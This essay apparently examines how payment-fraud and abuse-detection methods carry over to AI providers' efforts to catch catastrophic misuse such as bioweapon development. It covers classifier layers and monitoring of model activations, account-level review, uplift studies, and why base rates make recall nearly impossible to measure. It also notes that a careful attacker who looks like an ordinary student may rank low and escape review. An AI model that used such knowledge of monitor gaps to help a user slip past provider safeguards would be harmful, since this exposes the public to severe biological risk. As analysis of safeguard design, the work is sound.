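# Commercial abuse detection and catastrophic AI misuse

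## What abuse detection does and what counts as catastrophic misuse

Abuse detection means finding accounts that break an online service's rules and deciding what to do about them. Banks and card networks developed much of it to fight payment fraud, and advertising platforms, email providers and social networks added methods for fighting spam and fake accounts. Companies that sell access to AI models, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), inherited many of these tools, which were useful because the same card thieves and spammers turned up on their services. Unlike payment processors, these companies also worry that a customer might use a model to help build a weapon that kills a great many people.

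Commercial abuse is use that loses the provider money or customers, such as payment fraud, spam, fake accounts, resale and unauthorised copying of a model. Catastrophic misuse is deliberate use of a model to help cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, similarly covers only severe, large-scale scenarios such as the creation and use of a bioweapon. Providers also police many harms that fit neither definition, such as a threat against a neighbour.

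Biological weapons are the usual example of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for this focus. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily available laboratory equipment have also weakened material obstacles that used to protect the public without enforcement.

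### From sign-up to referral

The first checks happen at sign-up and are mostly about money. The provider typically has an email address or phone number, a card number and billing address, the bank's response to the first charge, an IP address that gives a rough location, and some device details. It can then open the account, refuse it, ask for more proof or cap early spending. Some developers also check locations against sanctions lists, though the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these lists match the actual threats imperfectly. Know-your-customer checks go further and verify who a customer is and whether their stated purpose is plausible. In July 2025 the Forum still classed identity checks for AI users as experimental or proposed. At sign-up, the customer has not yet sent the model any requests for the provider to review.

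Once the account is in use, the provider can run a misuse classifier, a model that scores requests, answers or internal activations (the numbers inside the main model as it computes) for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, describes several layers of checks. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor the activations and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs. These checks run in real time, and the immediate decision concerns a single answer.

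Providers can also draw evidence from an account's behaviour, such as how fast it sends requests, whether it shares a card or device with other accounts, and whether its owner keeps returning to a subject after refusals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known material, alongside classifiers and reasoning models. A provider can see patterns over time only if it can link one request to the next, and sometimes it cannot. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider can still block in real time, but it does not store the customer's prompts and answers, so an investigator has little to read afterwards. It can also be hard to tell users apart on a business account, which may carry the traffic of thousands of people. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each end user's requests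 so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

Human reviewers see more context and far fewer cases. At OpenAI, they read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation, and any relevant history, within limits on what they may open. They can find a violation, escalate the case for closer review, or dismiss it. A blocked answer does not by itself trigger human review. For biology and cybersecurity, accounts that reach set risk levels may get a deeper automated review and only "in certain cases" a manual one, according to the Astra card.

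OpenAI can do more than warn or ban a user. It may monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it, withdraw advanced biology capabilities, or suggest that the user apply for trusted access, a programme that gives verified users capabilities the company blocks for everyone else. In worse cases it suspends or bans the user. The company admits that action against whole accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". Dual-use research can serve both a beneficial purpose, such as making a vaccine, and a harmful one. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

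Referral, passing a user's case to the police or another authority, is the last and rarest step. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, and it applies this test flexibly because people seldom state a target, a method and a date. For biology, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says only that the company "may" notify law enforcement in egregious cases. The requirement that a risk be imminent is hard to apply to a laboratory project that could take months.

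### Two invented accounts

Suppose a thief buys a list of stolen card numbers and opens 500 accounts over a weekend to resell access. Any one account might pass as legitimate, but together they are hard to miss because they have billing addresses in thirty countries, share a handful of devices, and all reach their usage limits within an hour. The provider also finds out later whether it guessed right. The real cardholders dispute the payments, and each successful dispute leads to a chargeback, which reverses the payment, usually at the merchant's expense. The fraud team can use these chargebacks as labelled examples to improve the detector. If the detector missed twenty of the 500 accounts, the company has lost some money but can improve its detection by the following week.

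A customer who signed up under their real name and has paid on time with their own card for eight months might spend several weeks asking specialised questions about laboratory work with viruses. Each question is one a doctoral student might ask. Every commercial signal is good, and no cardholder will complain. Any evidence of misuse would be in what the person asks, in what order, what they do after a refusal, and whether their stated purpose fits the work. Banning a student would take a useful tool away from legitimate research, but if the customer intends harm and the provider leaves the account open, it may learn of its mistake only after an attack, or never.

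Commercial abuse and catastrophic misuse can overlap. Someone planning an attack could also use a stolen card or spread questions over several accounts, and tools that providers built to catch fraud might then flag them. These tools are much less useful against a would-be attacker who doesn't behave like a fraudster.

### Threshold, recall, precision and base rate

A detector usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system blocks, reviews, bans or reports. One provider can have several thresholds, such as a low one for a second automated check and a much higher one for reporting to the police. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision, because the detector flags more harmful cases but also more harmless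 ones.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, and moving the detector's threshold doesn't change it. A decent detector will catch plenty of real fraud among its flags when fraud is common, but even a very good one can flag mostly innocent people when harmful cases are very rare. Rarity also makes recall hard to measure, because that requires some knowledge of the cases the detector missed. Chargebacks provide this for card fraud, but AI companies get no comparable report of the weapons projects they missed.

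Biology safeguards that refuse more dangerous requests can also block more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Anthropic instead loosened its safeguards in August 2026. It cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

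### How seriously developers take the biological risk

How much a missed case matters depends partly on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with their other tools and sources. Anthropic measured one kind of uplift by giving people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, released in 2025, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only internet resources. A similar 2023 experiment with older models found no statistically significant difference.

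By late 2026 the big developers treat helping novices as a present risk and helping experts as a threshold their models may be approaching. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "High" in biology, meaning it could meaningfully assist novices in creating known threats, but not "Critical", which would mean helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Astra passed the indicative marks on three of four tests for High and on none of the four current tests for Critical. Anthropic uses a similar scale, in which CB-1 covers meaningful help with a known weapon for someone with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare expert talent needed for a novel weapon. In June Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's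 *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, says that the threshold for novel weapons was revised. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 in September, "with some uncertainty", and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets capability levels for biological misuse. Its 2026 revision, explained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, added an earlier tier that starts assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level.

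The main doubts concern laboratory work, where a good written answer may not rescue a failed experiment and much of the skill is tacit, learned by hand and seldom written down. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that physical access to laboratories and materials "remains a barrier", though not an absolute one. It still calls the High rating precautionary and says hands-on studies may change it. Two of the three tests that Astra passed may also have become too easy to be informative. In a 2024 pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory tasks, Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which is some evidence that tacit knowledge is not a great obstacle, but the pilot was too small and its protocols too simple to settle much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a newer exercise in which 13 of 16 participants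 working on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, called the task impossible in 16 hours without the model. However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that reached it. The evidence that models help with planning and troubleshooting is fairly strong, but it is unproven that this help would enable a novice to produce a working weapon. The developers' case for safeguards rests heavily on how much harm a mistake could do.

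### What remains of the commercial model

Some of these safeguards are specific to biology rather than adapted from fraud detection. OpenAI and Anthropic run dedicated biology classifiers, and both have separate access routes for scientists, which have no equivalent at payment companies. OpenAI vets organisations for its biology access programme. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to everybody, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply and pass verification.

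Blocking an answer with a classifier does not settle what to do about the person who asked. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer slipping past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If that is right, catching attackers depends a good deal on noticing persistence across weeks of use. When the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members' safety frameworks in 2025, all of them mentioned automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, but only some mentioned monitoring for abusive patterns over time. The Forum considers that kind of monitoring hard to do without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research.

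Linking accounts, ranking cases for reviewers and choosing between a ban and a referral are also the parts of the system most like commercial abuse work. The question is how far the methods, budgets, measures and habits of commercial abuse work still shape what providers find and what they do next. A team responsible for fraud losses has little reason to spend a week investigating one paying customer. Banning a card thief ends the provider's problem, but a banned user with a weapons project can continue it elsewhere. But a company that fears a catastrophe, or being blamed for one, may spend far more on biological misuse than is proportionate to the number of cases.

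## How payment fraud systems decide what to stop

An online shop that takes cards has to decide, usually within seconds, whether to accept an order from someone it knows almost nothing about. If it turns away a genuine customer, it loses the profit on the sale and perhaps the customer too. If it sells to a thief, it loses the goods and usually has to pay a fee. Most checks that stop thieves also put off some honest buyers, so the shop accepts some fraud as a cost of selling.

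The best-known version of this argument is payments writer Patrick McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022), which begins with who pays for fraud. When a thief uses a stolen card in the United States, the cardholder's bank normally refunds the cardholder, then recovers the money from the merchant's payment processor, which recovers it from the merchant. Most merchants absorb the cost, as they do rent. McKenzie puts the worldwide total at $10 billion to $20 billion a year.

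On this view, a head of fraud who aimed for zero fraud would be as foolish as a head of marketing who aimed to spend nothing. McKenzie gives the example of a shop that requires a handshake before every sale. This would work very well against foreign gangs, but would lose every customer who lives too far away to visit. Real checks involve a milder form of the same tradeoff. Asking for a billing address helps catch stolen cards, but each extra field on a checkout form tends to lose a few sales.

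Merchants therefore ration their checks. They examine first-time buyers more closely than customers of several years, and may ask for a texted code or a phone call only when an order looks especially risky. Thefts of old accounts are unusually dangerous because the thief inherits the trust the owner built up. The same rationing would favour the customer in the earlier example who asked about viruses after eight months of paying on time.

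*Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie's later commentary on the essay, credits the idea to Dan Davies, whose book *Lying for Money* describes fraud as an "equilibrium quantity". Checking costs money, so how much checking people choose to pay for determines how much fraud they get. McKenzie doesn't measure this in either piece, but the logic is easy to test on a single order.

### One order

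Suppose a shop sells an item for $100 that cost it $80. If it declines a legitimate order, it loses $20 of profit. If it accepts a fraudulent one, it has to return the $100 payment, so it loses the $80 item and perhaps another $20 in chargeback fees and staff time, for a total of $100.

If the chance of fraud is p, accepting the order earns the shop $20 with probability 1 − p and loses it $100 with probability p. The shop breaks even when 20 × (1 − p) = 100 × p, which gives p = 20/(20 + 100), or about 17%. It should decline orders riskier than that and accept the rest. For example, ten orders that each carry a 10% chance of fraud will on average bring nine good sales and one theft, for a profit of $180 − $100 = $80, so the shop should accept all ten.

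How much fraud risk a seller should accept depends heavily on its margin. If a $100 software subscription costs $5 to supply, wrongly refusing an order loses the seller $95, while accepting a fraudulent one loses $25, made up of the $5 and $20 in fees and staff time. The seller should therefore accept orders until the chance of fraud reaches 79%. For a $500 games console with a $25 margin, the threshold is about 5%. These prices are invented, but the results fit McKenzie's account of the industry, in which companies with margins above 90% tolerate a great deal of fraud and sellers of consoles or Apple hardware may hold a first order until they have spoken to the buyer. A subscription to an AI model falls somewhere in between, because a thief who resells access uses computing power that the provider has to pay for.

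The calculation leaves out some things that matter in practice. A customer who is wrongly refused may never come back, so refusals cost more than the margin lost on the order. The shop can also ask for more proof instead of accepting or refusing the order outright. Above all, it needs to know that about 17% of the orders scored at 17% are fraudulent, which it can only check afterwards.

### How the fraud team learns what it missed

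Merchants learn which orders were fraudulent largely from chargebacks, which arrive some weeks after the sale. A merchant labels disputed orders as fraud and orders still undisputed after a reasonable wait as genuine, then retrains its model on both and uses it to score new orders. Refused orders mostly drop out of this process because a payment that never happened can't produce a chargeback, so the merchant learns much less about the honest customers it turned away than about the thieves it let in.

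Much academic work on card fraud assumes that the correct labels arrive the next day. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem under working conditions, based on a system that its industrial partner used. The system monitors cards rather than shops, and it has several layers. Automatic checks cover details such as the PIN, the card's status and its spending limit. Simple rules then block the most obvious frauds before payment. After authorisation, more rules and a statistical model score each transaction against the cardholder's usual habits. One illustrative rule gives a score of 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after one on another continent. Investigators phone the cardholders in the highest-scoring cases to find out what happened.

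The researchers had more than 75 million online transactions by European cardholders, collected over three years. About 0.2% were fraudulent, which is a low base rate but still amounts to roughly 150,000 transactions.

Investigators have time to check only a few alerts a day, and if too many are false they may start to ignore the rest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore judge a detector by how many fraudulent cards it finds within the number that investigators can check. In their worked example, investigators check 100 cards on a day when 50 cards are fraudulent, and find 40 of them. Precision, the share of checked cards that are fraudulent, is 40%, and recall, the share of fraudulent cards that are found, is 80%. Even a perfect detector would have reached only 50% precision, because there were only 50 fraudulent cards to find. Investigators can calculate precision as soon as they finish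 their calls, but they must wait for late reports from cardholders to calculate recall.

Fraud systems often have to wait to learn which payments were fraudulent, and the delay varies. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the time between the first fraud on a card and when the card was blocked. Only 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Formal disputes can take longer, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a month as an example of the delay before most payments can be labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. Thieves change their methods and honest people change their shopping habits during that time, so a model trained only on complete, month-old data is always a little out of date.

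Investigators' findings are more recent than the fuller set of labels, but they cover only cards that already looked suspicious. A model trained on these findings alone may learn to tell suspicious cards apart but remain poor at recognising ordinary shopping. The researchers found that a standard statistical correction for this bias did not work. Instead, they trained one model on investigators' recent findings and another on the older, fuller labels, then averaged the two scores with equal weight. They retrained both models every day.

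Having investigators also check some cards at random would give the model less biased examples. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reject this as unrealistic because every check on a card that is probably fine leaves a riskier one unchecked, and investigators would ignore the request. Card companies need random checks less than most organizations do, since cardholders will eventually report much of the fraud that investigators missed.

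### Visa's limit on merchants

Left to its own arithmetic, the software seller above would accept orders that were more likely than not to be fraudulent. Card networks don't allow merchants that much freedom. Under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, Visa watches both merchants and their acquirers, the banks or payment companies that process card payments for them. It calculates one ratio each month for payments made without the card present, such as online purchases:

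(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

A cardholder's bank files a fraud report when it suspects the cardholder did not authorise a payment. Disputes cover every kind of complaint, including goods that never arrived.

The rules have changed several times since Visa launched the programme in April 2025, and payment companies' summaries don't always agree on the dates. According to Visa, the present formula took effect on 1 June 2025. On 1 April 2026 the limit for merchants in the Asia-Pacific region, Canada, the EU and the United States fell from 2.2% of transactions to 1.5%, which was already the limit in Latin America. Visa classes a merchant as excessive only if it also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. The payment processor Stripe's guide *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs* gives the same figures as of December 2026, and PayPal's *Fall 2026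 Release* lists no later change to Visa's limits or fees. The main exception to the 1.5% limit is Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the limit is still 2.2%, with a minimum of 150 fraud reports and disputes worth $75,000 in total.

The fees depend on the acquirer's record as well as the merchant's, as PayPal's *April 2026 RELEASE GUIDE* sets out:

| Who exceeds the limit | Ratio | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
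|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 1.5% or more | $8 |
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to 0.7% | $4, for merchants at 0.5% or more |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8, for merchants at 0.5% or more |

A merchant with 100,000 Visa payments a month would reach both the ratio threshold and the minimum count at 1,500 events, and would owe $12,000. A merchant with 40,000 payments and 1,000 events has a higher ratio, 2.5%, but is below the minimum count, so it pays only if Visa has flagged its acquirer. First-time offenders get a three-month grace period, according to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025), and must, within 15 days of being notified, submit a plan to fix the problem.

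*Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, by Checkout.com, another payment company, explains that Visa changed some of these numbers in response to feedback from payment companies and merchants. Visa raised the minimum count from 1,000 to 1,500, cut the fees, and delayed the lower merchant limit from January 2026 to April.

The fees alone barely affect the decision on a single order. A fraudulent purchase can count twice, as a fraud report and as a dispute, so it may add $16 to the merchant's loss. This lowers the break-even point from 17% to about 15% for the $100 item and from 79% to 70% for the software seller, which is still a very high rate of fraud to accept. The greater threat is that a network can eventually refuse to process a merchant's payments, and few online businesses could survive without cards.

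Visa counts a dispute even if the merchant wins it, and usually even if the merchant had already refunded the customer, according to Stripe's *Monitoring program FAQ*. Waiting for outcomes would delay the figures by months, and the networks care more about whether merchants prevent disputes than whether they win them. Merchants can improve the ratio without stopping any fraud by settling disputes early through approved services, because Visa leaves those disputes out.

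The count can also include fraud that costs the merchant nothing. When the cardholder's bank confirms a buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, an extra check at the checkout, the bank generally bears the loss if the payment is fraudulent. But the bank must still report the fraud, and Berryman (2026), in *The fraud report is a third ledger*, points out that the report counts toward the merchant's ratio. A merchant close to the limit therefore has a reason to prevent fraud even when the bank would bear the loss.

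The ratio doesn't measure severity. A stolen card used for a $5 purchase counts as much as one used for $5,000. Some other rules measure size in money, such as the $75,000 minimum mentioned above and a Mastercard programme that applies only when a merchant has more than $50,000 in fraud-related chargebacks. In October 2026 Visa also began a programme for the Asia-Pacific region that combines several signs of risk, including the value of fraud and the share of declined payments, to catch bad merchants early. Visa does not publish the programme's thresholds.

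An AI company that takes Visa cards is a merchant like any other. If a thief buys a subscription with a stolen card, the purchase can add one or two events to the company's ratio, regardless of whether the thief then uses the subscription to write spam or to ask for help with a pathogen. If a customer is planning an attack but pays with their own card, the purchase adds no events.

### The conditions that make this work

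Card fraud systems work as well as they do because fraud is frequent, labels arrive promptly, losses are bounded, and whoever sets the threshold for stopping a payment bears the loss. These conditions hold well for card payments, though not perfectly.

The number of frauds a card company sees matters more than the base rate. One fraud in 500 payments is rare for any single customer, but a large company sees enough of them to tell fairly quickly whether a new rule is helping. It can also compare two thresholds by their results rather than by opinion.

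Most of the labels arrive within days or weeks, which is soon enough to be useful. Some are wrong, because some cardholders never notice a theft and others dispute purchases they made. But people have a good reason to complain when money disappears from their account, so a month without a complaint is decent evidence that a payment was genuine.

The merchant can base decisions on average profit because the loss on each order is limited. A mistake on the $100 order costs about $100, which the profit on five good orders covers. It therefore makes sense to ship to someone who has a 10% chance of being a thief. This reasoning would be reckless if one bad order could destroy the company or kill people who had nothing to do with the sale.

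Merchants also have a reason to choose their thresholds carefully, because they pay for the goods if they are too lenient and lose sales if they are too strict. Card payments meet this condition, that whoever sets the threshold bears the losses, least reliably. With 3-D Secure the bank may pay for the fraud instead, and identity theft can cause victims trouble that no refund covers. McKenzie, who generally trusts companies to weigh these costs for themselves, sees a case for regulation where they can "spend other people's risk budgets". The problem is greater on an advertising platform such as Meta's, where scam advertisements mainly hurt the users who fall for them. Visa's programme partly corrects the problem for cards by charging merchants for some fraud that other people pay for, but Visa can do this only because the cardholder's bank has to report the fraud.

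## What changes when the harm is rare and severe

The calculation that gave the online shop a threshold of 17% works for any decision about whether to act on a suspicious case. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). If a case has probability p of being harmful, acting on it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and leaving it alone costs p × C_FN. The two are equal when

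p = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Above that probability, acting is cheaper.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version of this rule that also accounts for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Under it, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's illustration, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, since this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, since this annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it reaches about 2%.

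The rule requires a real probability, which a detector's score may not be. When harmful examples are scarce, developers often train a detector on data where such examples are much more common than in real life. Elkan also showed how to correct for this. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless accounts gives one account a score of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one real account in a million is harmful, the corrected odds are roughly 99 to 1,000,000, a probability of about 0.01%. The correction assumes that each kind of account looks the same in real life as in training.

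### The company's threshold and society's

Suppose a false alarm about a possible weapons project costs $100 in staff time and lost goodwill. A miss costs the company $10,000 on average. It costs society $1 million on average, because most missed attempts come to nothing but a few could kill many people. The best threshold is then 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1%, for the company and 100 ÷ 1,000,100, or about 0.01%, for society.

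The company's interests conflict with society's for every customer between those thresholds. If a customer has a 0.2% chance of planning an attack, ignoring them costs society an expected $2,000 and the company an expected $20. Acting costs $100, so a company that considers only its own costs will leave the customer alone, even if it is careful and its detector works well.

Standard tools leave the choice of costs to the user. A guide from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, cites Elkan and shows how to find the threshold that minimises a business's own costs, with card fraud as one example. An AI company could use the same method for biological misuse, but it would get the 1% threshold unless somebody entered the cost to the public.

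A company's loss is capped because its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. A pathogen would also mostly harm people who aren't the company's customers, and investigators might never learn that the attacker used a model, or which one.

The usual reply is that reputation and liability raise the cap, because customers, courts and governments could ruin a company whose model had helped with a mass killing. Executives who expect this have reason to be careful, but whether that incentive is strong enough depends on the size of the attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that an engineered epidemic would kill 2.5 million people and values each death at roughly $8 million, for a total harm of about $20 trillion. If a company worth $1 trillion would lose everything if investigators traced such an attack to its model, and they had a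 50% chance of doing so, its expected loss from the attack would be $500 billion. That is one-fortieth of the harm, so the company's threshold would still be about forty times too high.

Fear for its reputation might make a large AI company too cautious about small attacks while still leaving it not cautious enough about the worst ones. Five deaths come to about $40 million on the same valuation, and the company could lose more than that from the publicity alone.

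The $1 million figure for a miss may also be far too low. Righetti considers a scenario in which AI makes many more science graduates able to produce a dangerous virus and helps them plan an attack, with no new safeguards. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a group of up to five would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. The 1.0% figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.6%.

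If a billion people used AI and one in a million of them made an attempt, there would be 1,000 attempts a year. Spreading $100 billion of harm over them gives $100 million each, which lowers the threshold for a $100 action to a one-in-a-million chance that a user will make an attempt. The average user poses that much risk, so under the rule, providers would act against everyone. Banning everyone is absurd, but providers already apply a mild version of the same policy when they refuse to answer a few dangerous questions for all users.

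The threshold also depends on what the provider plans to do. If a missed case costs $1 million, a one-cent automated second check is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is at least one in 100 million. If a mistaken police referral does $10,000 of harm to an innocent customer, the threshold for a referral is about 1%.

### How rare biological attacks have been

Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, report that biological agents account for 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. The number of incidents depends on what researchers include. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a 2025 review, gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2023) uses broader criteria and counts 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective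 Biosecurity* (2017) reports estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year for crimes and terrorism together, many of them hoaxes or threats. Most caused few or no casualties. The anthrax letters of 2001, the best-known recent case, killed five people in the United States.

Such attacks are rare partly because they are hard to carry out. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had plenty of money and scientific expertise, but *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025) notes that the cult failed in ten attempts to use biological agents. Righetti says the difficulty probably also discourages people from trying.

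If AI makes the work easier, the past will be a poor guide to the future. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed a letter to Congress in June 2026 warning of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers would "meaningfully erode". These historical counts also leave out most of what a provider would want to catch, such as someone who asks a model for help over several weeks and then gives up. Nobody knows how many AI users are making a real attempt, so any base rate in an example is a guess.

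### Ten attempts among ten million accounts

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, ten of which belong to people actually trying to build a biological weapon. Its detector catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags one harmless account in a thousand. A card company uses a detector with the same error rates on 10 million payments, 0.5% of which are fraudulent. In both cases, a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each flag.

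| | AI accounts | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 10 | 50,000 |
| True flags | 9 | 45,000 |
| False flags | about 10,000 | 9,950 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 82% |
| Total review time | about 2,500 hours | about 13,700 hours |
| Review time per harmful case found | 278 hours | 18 minutes |

The detectors raise almost the same number of false flags. The card company's reviewers find fraud in four out of five cases, while the AI company's reviewers see about 1,100 harmless customers for each real attempt. A full-time reviewer at the AI company might close several thousand cases a year and find only a handful of attempts.

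At $100 a false alarm, the AI company's flags cost $1 million. If acting on the nine true flags stops the attempts, society avoids $9 million in expected harm and is $8 million better off. The company, however, avoids only $90,000 and loses about $910,000. The 0.09% precision falls between the two thresholds, so these flags are worth acting on for society but not for the company.

Raising recall to 100% would find one more attempt and leave precision at 0.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false flags and reduce review time to about 250 hours. If there were 100 attempts among the 10 million accounts, the original detector's precision would be only about 0.9%.

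Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If every ten records are grouped into one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. That base rate is twenty times higher than in the AI example.

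Suppose a network has about 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, so even if it catches both intrusions, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the detector must catch every intrusion and raise a false alarm on only one event in 100,000. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real. Whether the person on duty can trust an alarm therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the share of intrusions caught.

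Axelsson worried that security staff would learn to ignore alarms that were usually wrong, even if they had time to check them all. No experiments had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. An AI company's reviewers would face a much higher share of false alarms.

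Some of the intrusion detectors that Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times the acceptable level, while others came close to it. One of these better detectors looked for known signs of attack, but detection rates for such systems fell sharply when the attacks were new. Axelsson left open whether intrusion detection was hopeless, and thought that proving it was would take as much work as proving it wasn't.

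One option is to wait after the first alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set a waiting time, as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. If a provider could wait for a second, independent alarm with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, only about ten of the 10 million harmless accounts would trigger both. But real alarms are seldom independent. A virologist who triggers the detector once for an innocent reason will probably trigger it again for the same reason.

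### Why missed attempts stay hidden

Missed payment fraud can show up later as a chargeback, but a weapons project that nobody noticed produces no similar signal, so a provider can't work out its recall from its own records. A provider that caught nine attempts has 90% recall if there were ten in total and 3% if there were 300.

Reading a random sample of accounts is of limited help. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 accounts, which takes 25,000 hours at 15 minutes each, and find no attempts. If a share q of all accounts is harmful, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − q)^100,000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. The provider can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, more than about 300 attempts among its 10 million accounts, but it can't tell whether there are 250, ten or none.

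If there were ten attempts, a sample of 100,000 accounts would miss all of them 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, reviewers would need to check about 2.6 million accounts, which would take 650,000 hours. They would also have to recognise the attempt.

The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because harmless cases are plentiful, but small tests can still mislead. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service for detecting harmful text, found several categories in which the service flagged none of 115 to 118 harmless English examples. The actual false-alarm rate could still be 3.2%, and *SITO* calculates that only one flag in five would be correct at that rate. A provider can solve this problem by testing more harmless examples, since about 3,000 with no false flags would support a claimed rate of 0.1% or less. It can't measure recall as precisely because it doesn't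 have thousands of known attempts at catastrophic misuse to test.

Statisticians have a partial remedy for rare events. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model output is rare enough, ordinary sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. They sample more from where the output is likely, then give those samples less weight so that the final estimate is still correct. They demonstrated this on a small model that writes children's stories.

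Reviewers could do something similar by reading more of the accounts that a detector ranks as suspicious. This would improve the estimate if most real attempts ranked near the top. But if a careful attacker looks like an ordinary student, the account will rank low and reviewers will rarely see it. Planting known test cases also measures recall, but only for attempts like the planted ones.

A provider may also be unsure whether the cases it finds are misuse, whereas a fraud team could phone the cardholder to check a suspicious payment. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped several scientists whose work with Claude might have helped a weapons programme, but could not tell whether the research was legitimate, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026).

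### The argument over data mining for terrorists

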